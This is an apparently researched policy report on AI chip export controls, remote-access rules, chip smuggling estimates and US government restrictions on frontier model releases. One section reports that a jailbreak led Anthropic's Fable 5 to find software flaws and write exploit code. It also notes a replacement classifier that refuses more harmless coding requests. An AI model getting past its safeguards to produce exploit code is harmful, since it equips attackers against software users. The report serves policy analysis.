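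The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. A Chinese company could therefore rent from an American data centre instead. Tan thinks Chinese companies have preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home, but that preference may weaken if the alternative is no compute. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate both kinds of renting, has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

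### What 12,000,000 units means

BIS measures each chip's total processing performance (TPP) from the manufacturer's published speed:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length.

Most of what an AI chip does is multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion of these a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the 8 is the bit length, or the number of binary digits in each number. On 16-bit numbers, the H100 runs at half the speed and gets the same score. Including the bit length stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter numbers.

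Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. The National Law Review commentary gives the equivalents for other chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low threshold. Based on Sastry and colleagues' power figures for a large cluster, 758 H100s would draw only about a megawatt before cooling and networking. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Even the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million units a year without a licence. Tencent's 15,000 B200s come to 540 million units, or 45 times the new threshold.

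Tan also describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If these were B200s, they provided nearly seven times the threshold computing power. Tan considers that enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too little to train a new one. The rule therefore requires a licence for projects much smaller than frontier training. This makes it harder to assemble a large amount of compute from small contracts, but it also creates more paperwork for ordinary commercial customers.

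For a similar reason, the BIS rule adds up the compute at data centres that operate as a unified whole, whether the link between them is physical or digital. If sites share workloads over a network, customers can use them much like one large data centre, and developers can spread a training run over several clusters. For example, if an operator rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites, each site provides 7.9 million units, which is below the threshold, but the two together provide 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

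### Whether the restriction dates from 2023

BIS had previously advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale quotes the guidance. On that view, a Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives only the results of calculations.

BIS now says that part of the restriction has existed since 2023. That year's rule requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS argues that "for" is broader than "to". According to the introduction to the 2026 rule, the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" shipments that a Chinese company receives. It also applies if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's compute. BIS advises companies that broke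 the licence requirement to report themselves.

The older test and the new one cover different data centres. A small site with 200 H100s that rents 120 of them to a Chinese company would provide under 2 million units, far below the new threshold, but the 2023 rule as BIS now reads it would apply because the Chinese company is the site's main user. A site with 10,000 H100s that rents 1,000 of them to the same company would exceed the new threshold but fall outside the 2023 rule, because it rents out only a tenth of its capacity.

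Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past rentals contestable. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. WilmerHale doubts that existing law gives BIS the authority for the whole rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance from May 2026 under which the 2023 requirement covered exports to Chinese companies abroad, which is not the same as renting to them. Tan wrote that same month that renting was perfectly legal.

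A company that had followed BIS's published advice would have had little reason to read "for" as BIS does, though that reading is possible. Such a company must now decide whether to admit to something it believed was lawful. The dispute matters less for future contracts, where the threshold is explicit, although a court could still find that BIS exceeded its powers.

### How many chips reached China anyway

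The most detailed estimate of smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

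Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many dealers were selling restricted chips inside China and how many chips each sold. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

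The two methods' agreement is reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, also with a wide range. Its estimate is not fully independent of Epoch AI's, because both drew on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security.

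Trade statistics offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The cases researchers can document from public records are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. It considers these figures a clear underestimate.

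Prices suggest that the controls make chips scarce in China and smuggling profitable. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 internationally, but one sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. Buyers would be unlikely to pay more than four times the normal price if they could easily get the chips another way. The $2.2 million difference is the reward for smuggling a rack. If the authorities catch one sale in four, the penalty must be at least $8.8 million a rack to deter a smuggler who cares only about money. The penalty needed could be lower, because smugglers have costs and must share the profit, and many fear prison more than a fine.

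In the largest prosecution so far, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors have yet to prove in court most of the allegations in Epoch AI's database. One case that led to a plea deal involved 1,776 H100s, about an eightieth of the compute in the Supermicro case.

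### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company spun off from a Chinese gaming business, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it counted the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but nobody has shown that publicly, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

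US authorities began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, according to Raj in *Explained*. BIS added Megaspeed to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. Exports of US technology to companies on that list require a licence. Nvidia's private ban was therefore stricter than the government's treatment of Megaspeed for 17 months.

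BIS acted after the case had become a scandal. News reports had revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, an accusation that China calls groundless. *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay and that Democrats in Congress opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the investigation. BIS had added no company to the list since October 2025. Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* reports that BIS listed six other companies along with Megaspeed, including a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denied diverting chips.

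Shortages of staff and money may explain part of the delay. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that policing hardware exports already strains BIS's resources. The remote-access rule extends that work to customers of foreign data centres. Sellers and cloud companies must do most of the checking, but BIS still has to read the reports, decide on licence applications and catch companies that lie.

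### Licensed chips that China did not want

The United States has also loosened one of its limits. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but better memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of refusing licences for such sales with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. It also requires buyers to check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

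BIS reportedly caps these licences at 75,000 chips per customer (King, 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). That is about 99 times the compute that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The two limits are consistent because the first applies to approved buyers and the second to unapproved ones. Still, licensing this much compute suggests that the US government is not sure that every Chinese use of it would be dangerous.

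Few of the chips seem to have reached China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counted 250,000 H200s made for China and noted reports that Nvidia was moving production capacity to newer chips. Tom's Hardware described the shipments as stalled in *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

China's own policy partly explains the low sales of American chips there. In late 2025, Beijing told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and told those less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly set to ban foreign-made AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Low sales are therefore poor evidence that American controls work. The price of a smuggled B300 rack suggests that many Chinese companies would still buy the newest chips if both governments let them.

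### The effect on Chinese AI

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The controls are not the only cause of this gap, since China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined and so have less to spend. People inside the Chinese industry feel the shortage. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several of the leading companies, concludes that a lack of compute was holding them back.

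It is harder to say how much worse this has made Chinese models. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. King estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s, and thinks the lower figure is more likely. That would make renting about as large a source of compute as smuggling. The 2022 and 2023 controls thus left a legal or apparently legal way around them. The models Chinese companies built in those years therefore can't show what a complete control would do, but the November rule will be a better test.

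Two analysts at ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one by adding up supply and the other by estimating demand, without first seeing each other's results. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The ChinaTalk article on supply argues that the US government needs customer checks at cloud companies even if it blocks nobody, because otherwise it can't know how China uses American compute.

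### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry faster. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, and their orders help pay for better chips. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Its founder leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Tan adds that limits on renting may also lead data centres in Southeast Asia to choose Chinese chips, which come without American paperwork.

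Supporters of the controls answer that extra demand doesn't help Huawei much if it can't make enough chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to 23 million. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make that year, it would reach only about 11%. McGuire also argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay.

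This reply is convincing for the next few years, but it depends on separate limits on selling chipmaking machines. Limits on selling AI chips create demand for Huawei's products, and the limits on machines keep Huawei's Chinese manufacturer from meeting that demand with better ones. If the limits on machines failed, the limits on chips would look much more like a subsidy for Huawei. Epoch AI's forecast also becomes less certain after 2030, when Huawei plans to use a new method of stacking circuits.

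It is also unclear how much of China's effort to make its own chips comes from the controls. In July 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and China then restricted imports of it. Beijing may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, or three years of American restrictions may have convinced it that relying on Nvidia was too risky. In either case, selling China more chips now is unlikely to make it stop developing its own.

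### Limits that companies set themselves

Nvidia began to limit its customers' Chinese business months before the remote-access rule. In the summer of 2026, its sales staff told cloud companies that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from customers outside China, according to TechRadar, which cites the Financial Times. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* adds that the policy covers only new contracts and does not seem to appear in any official document. Nvidia also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half that year. No law explicitly set these limits, but a cloud company that ignored them could lose its supply of chips.

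Nvidia probably would not have set these conditions without the law. It earns money when cloud companies buy chips to serve Chinese customers, and it responded to the reports by saying that American policy encourages those companies "to win business everywhere they can". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after the Commerce Department asked for its records. By the summer of 2026, the House had passed the remote-access bill and BIS had reminded exporters that the 2023 rule was still in force. The 51% condition also closely resembles the test BIS published in November, under which a Chinese company may not use more than half of a data centre's compute. That may be a coincidence, but Nvidia would have had good reason to choose the same limit if it expected such a rule.

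Cloud companies provide a clearer test of voluntary restraint, because until November most people in the industry thought they could legally rent computing power to Chinese AI developers. Many signed contracts with these customers for five to seven years rather than turning them away. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run on their chips, partly to protect privacy, and King is not aware of any that tells the US government how much compute its Chinese customers use. Their customer checks could keep out names on a sanctions list but did not limit Chinese AI companies' access to compute.

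Businesses reacted quickly once there was a rule. In *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, Singh cites a CNBC report that sellers told specialised AI cloud companies to exclude all Chinese customers if they wanted more chips. This is stricter than the rule, which lets a data centre provide up to 12,000,000 units without a licence. But a seller that allows some Chinese customers has to keep proving that they stay below the threshold, so allowing none is less work. Within two weeks of the announcement, sellers appeared to be looking for new buyers for chips meant for data centres that would have served Chinese companies.

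## Enforced rules on model weights and model access

The United States has restricted AI models much less than the chips they run on. Its first export control on model weights was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required companies to get a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (individual additions and multiplications). A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its top speed for 16-bit numbers would take about a month to do that many operations. Most transfers to companies from the 18 favoured countries were exempt, and BIS planned to refuse most other applications.

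The rule controlled access to model weights but not use of the model, so a customer in a restricted country could still have used the same model through a chat window. It exempted weights that anyone could already download, and also closed models less powerful than the best downloadable one. Keeping a model secret achieves little once one at least as good is freely available. However, a developer anywhere, including in China, could have exempted more closed models by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

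In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so there is no record of what a control on weights achieves. The rule might have changed little at first, since companies that sell access to closed models already have a commercial reason to keep the weights to themselves.

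### The offer of early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company released it only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would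 get early access. The 30 days would come before those partners got the model, so the public might wait longer.

Under the order, nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Formally, then, the order created a voluntary norm, and a company that did not share its model before launch would break no law.

### Two models withdrawn

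Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered people inside and outside the United States, including foreign nationals employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

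The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same code. If so, the directive kept foreigners away from an ability they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government did not publish its own evidence. Officials may also have worried more about what the next jailbreak would make Fable 5 do than about this one.

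According to Just Security, the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends chip companies such letters about particular customers in China, but it had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government about their concerns.

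On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

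Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic withdrew the model within hours of the government ordering it to. Few episodes come so close to a direct comparison between requests and orders, because the company, the model and the government were the same. It is much harder to show whether the order made anyone safer.

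### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the directive, on 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get the new model at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer.

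Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described this as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on 7 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The public got the model on 9 July.

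Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI knew it might have to stagger the launch, so it would have shown some caution anyway. But it had not expected the government to approve each customer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI gave up almost two weeks of public sales on a finished product, which is a more expensive effect than most voluntary promises since 2023 have had. It is less clear whether a request alone could have produced it.

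### Did a voluntary scheme become a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it could not. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. He argues at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that no single step created a licence, but that the government now sets the standards, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public may have it. In his view, the directive against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer.

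A licensing system normally has an authority that gives permission, a penalty for going ahead without it, published criteria, and a way to appeal. In June and July the first two existed in practice. OpenAI waited for approval, having just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" (Fortune (2026)). He may have meant it, but OpenAI could have cooperated sincerely while also knowing what might happen if it refused.

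However, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve private companies' releases, although the report's two anonymous sources described officials doing roughly that. The directive to Anthropic also came under a different law, after the release and before the framework existed. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department since February over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so its treatment may be a poor guide to how other companies would be treated.

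The evidence since August is thinner. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework but decided to show it only to selected companies. Leaked details suggest that it exempts open-source models and limits the use of a new model by its developer's own employees during the 30-day review (Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying Axios). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text and the legal authority behind it. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)).

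Whether the framework is voluntary depends on what happens to a developer that releases a covered model without a review. Conner is right if the developer receives a letter like Anthropic's, but not if nothing happens. Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has done this, because the list of covered models is also secret. Conner's description fits the two releases of early summer well, but he has not shown that a standing system exists.

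The arrangement is in some ways worse for companies than an ordinary licence, where applicants can read the criteria and challenge a refusal. A developer may not know whether its model is covered. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer for something they knew so little about. Conner also worries about favouritism, since an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other.

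Some of this secrecy is avoidable. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the hacking tests classified but publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether a review applies to them. Conner wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace the voluntary scheme with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

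Any such law would face a constitutional challenge. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their First Amendment rights, and American courts are suspicious of rules that require permission before publishing. The government would also need people to do the testing. The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

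### Laws with stated duties and penalties

The European Union, California and New York have taken the more usual approach of setting out developers' duties in law. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold, is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer has further duties. The developer can argue to the European Commission that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category.

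California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act apply mainly to large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as California's |
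| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, keep the model secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
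| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Can the authority withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |

The fines differ greatly for a big company. One with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while 3% of its annual sales is $600 million, or eleven days' worth. By the earlier formula for fines, California's penalty can get a company to file a report but could hardly stop a profitable launch, and it wasn't designed to. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach.

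California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, though they may redact details that would help a thief. The EU requires adequate security for both the model and the buildings and machines that hold it. Neither law guarantees good security, but California now requires disclosure on a subject about which most companies published nothing under the voluntary White House commitments of 2023.

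SB 53 also lets an authority enforce a company's own framework, which gives the company more reason to word it loosely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that a sentence in its framework seemed to require for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and that the sentence required the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

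No fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models or under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's rules.

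The American state laws may not last. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that in December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to set up a group to sue states over AI laws. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, and members of both parties have circulated a draft federal law that would temporarily override some state rules, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

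### Open weights: before publication or never

The government could take Fable 5 offline in an evening because Anthropic held the weights. If Anthropic had published them on 9 June, the directive three days later would have come too late to stop people from using the model, and anyone running a downloaded copy could have left out the new classifier.

Publication cannot be undone, so supporters of restrictions argue that a regulator has to act before the weights are released, with a good idea of what people will do with the model once they have removed its safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, give a rough sense of how much safeguards matter. The company describes Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, as better at exploiting software flaws than any other model. Publishing the weights of Fable 5 would in effect have meant publishing Mythos 5 too, because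 people could have removed the additional safeguards.

People who oppose restrictions can point to the same fortnight in June. A foreign hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost access overnight, without explanation and through no fault of its own. Nobody can cut off an organisation that holds its own copy of a model. Open weights also allow independent research, which matters more when the official testing centre has stopped publishing. OpenAI's complaint that limits keep tools from defenders also applies, since a small utility company is unlikely to be on any list of trusted partners.

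Much of the disagreement is about what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a published model adds by letting people do harm they could not already do with other tools. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. This conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it rested on a lack of evidence rather than evidence of safety, and models have since become much better at hacking.

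The argument that restriction weakens safety is strongest for models well behind the frontier, because outside researchers gain a lot from them and attackers gain little. It is weaker for a model that would be better at hacking than any other available for download. Researchers can still usefully study such a model on the developer's servers, though less freely, and attackers can't use it there without passing the developer's checks.

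### Releasing a model in tiers

Tiered release is meant to keep some of the benefits of both. The developer gives a model first to a few testers, then to vetted defenders, then to the public through a service it controls, and publishes the weights last, if at all. OpenAI did a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing the weights of its four sizes between February and November. This kept the largest size from the public only until August, when two graduate students released a copy they had built themselves.

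Before it published gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biological and hacking tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and concluded that even then it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. A rule could require this kind of test for every open-weight release above a certain level of compute. It would have to specify who runs the test and what result blocks publication. If the only criterion were whether better models are already available, the standard would loosen with every new release, as companies' own frameworks can.

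If the leaks about the August framework are accurate, US officials review closed models and exempt open ones, even though only closed models can be recalled after release. That difference suggests that open models need review more. Officials may have thought that open models were less capable, or harder to restrict under the First Amendment. They may also have wanted American open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. The exemption gives a developer that dislikes the review a small extra incentive to publish its weights.

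### When the model comes from another country

A national rule has the least power over a model that a foreign company has already published. No American directive could make Moonshot AI withdraw its new Kimi K3, for example. According to Reporter.gr, a Greek news site, Moonshot has released the weights of earlier Kimi models, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 was close to the leading American models on independent benchmarks and ahead on some.

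A government can still forbid its own agencies to use the model, or order local websites and cloud companies to stop hosting it. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from the safety duties. That gives a foreign company with European customers a reason to comply, but a company that wants only prestige or downloads can ignore a fine because nobody can collect it. Controls on chips may be more effective, because they limit how large a model a foreign developer can train next and how many copies its users can run.

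Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that American limits on model releases threaten to slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. The harm would be serious if the limits lasted for months. Limits of two or three weeks, like those in June, seem unlikely to make many customers switch on their own, but customers may also start to doubt that an American model will stay available.

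A restriction can delay access to a dangerous ability. If American developers hold back the weights of a model with such an ability, and a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model eight months later, the restriction has delayed open access to that ability by eight months at most. If the foreign model is already out, as Anthropic's tests suggest it was for the flaws in the Amazon report, there is no delay. Eight months could still matter a great deal if defenders used them to repair software. The June order set up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure are to find flaws and distribute the fixes. This work is useful even if no models are restricted.

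## How breaches could be detected

Norms and rules both depend on somebody noticing a breach, because a rival can't retaliate against a training run it doesn't know about and a regulator can't fine a smuggler it hasn't detected. Radar shows when a state blows up a satellite, but investigators may need months to trace a cyberattack. AI breaches also range from easy to detect, such as building an oversized data centre, to hard to detect, such as copying a model's weights.

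### Chip sales and rented compute

An exporter's records show who bought a chip, but not where it went afterwards. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rated ten ways to check. They think the United States could introduce all ten within about a year. The ratings are based on their own judgement, not on tests.

They rate checks of shipping documents low, because smugglers can forge them. They rate on-site inspections high, but inspections are expensive and smugglers prepare for them. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

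A cheaper method is to tell an owner to send particular chips, picked at random, to a US embassy within a day or two. If 10% of the owner's chips have gone to China, a request for 20 chips has an 88% chance of including at least one of those. If only 1% have gone, the chance is 18%.

Authorities could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a signature that only it can produce. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method can't track a chip in transit, and a smuggler can keep a chip offline, so authorities would have to inspect any chip that doesn't reply.

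On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its tool to report which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, well under 1% of the world's stock. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress was still considering the Act on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

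Cloud providers already know how many chips each customer uses because they bill for them. An auditor can compare the bills with the records of which chips each customer had. This check works poorly if the customer is a front company or splits its business among several providers. For example, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. If those operators had no other covered customers, each would supply about 11.1 million units, just under the threshold in the November rule. To detect this, providers would have to share information, as banks do about fraud.

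### Large and hidden data centres

How easily outsiders can find a data centre depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Such a site needs far larger cooling equipment than an ordinary building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

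The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Nobody had tried to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 H100 chips. They think hiding 100,000 would be difficult, but they can't rule it out.

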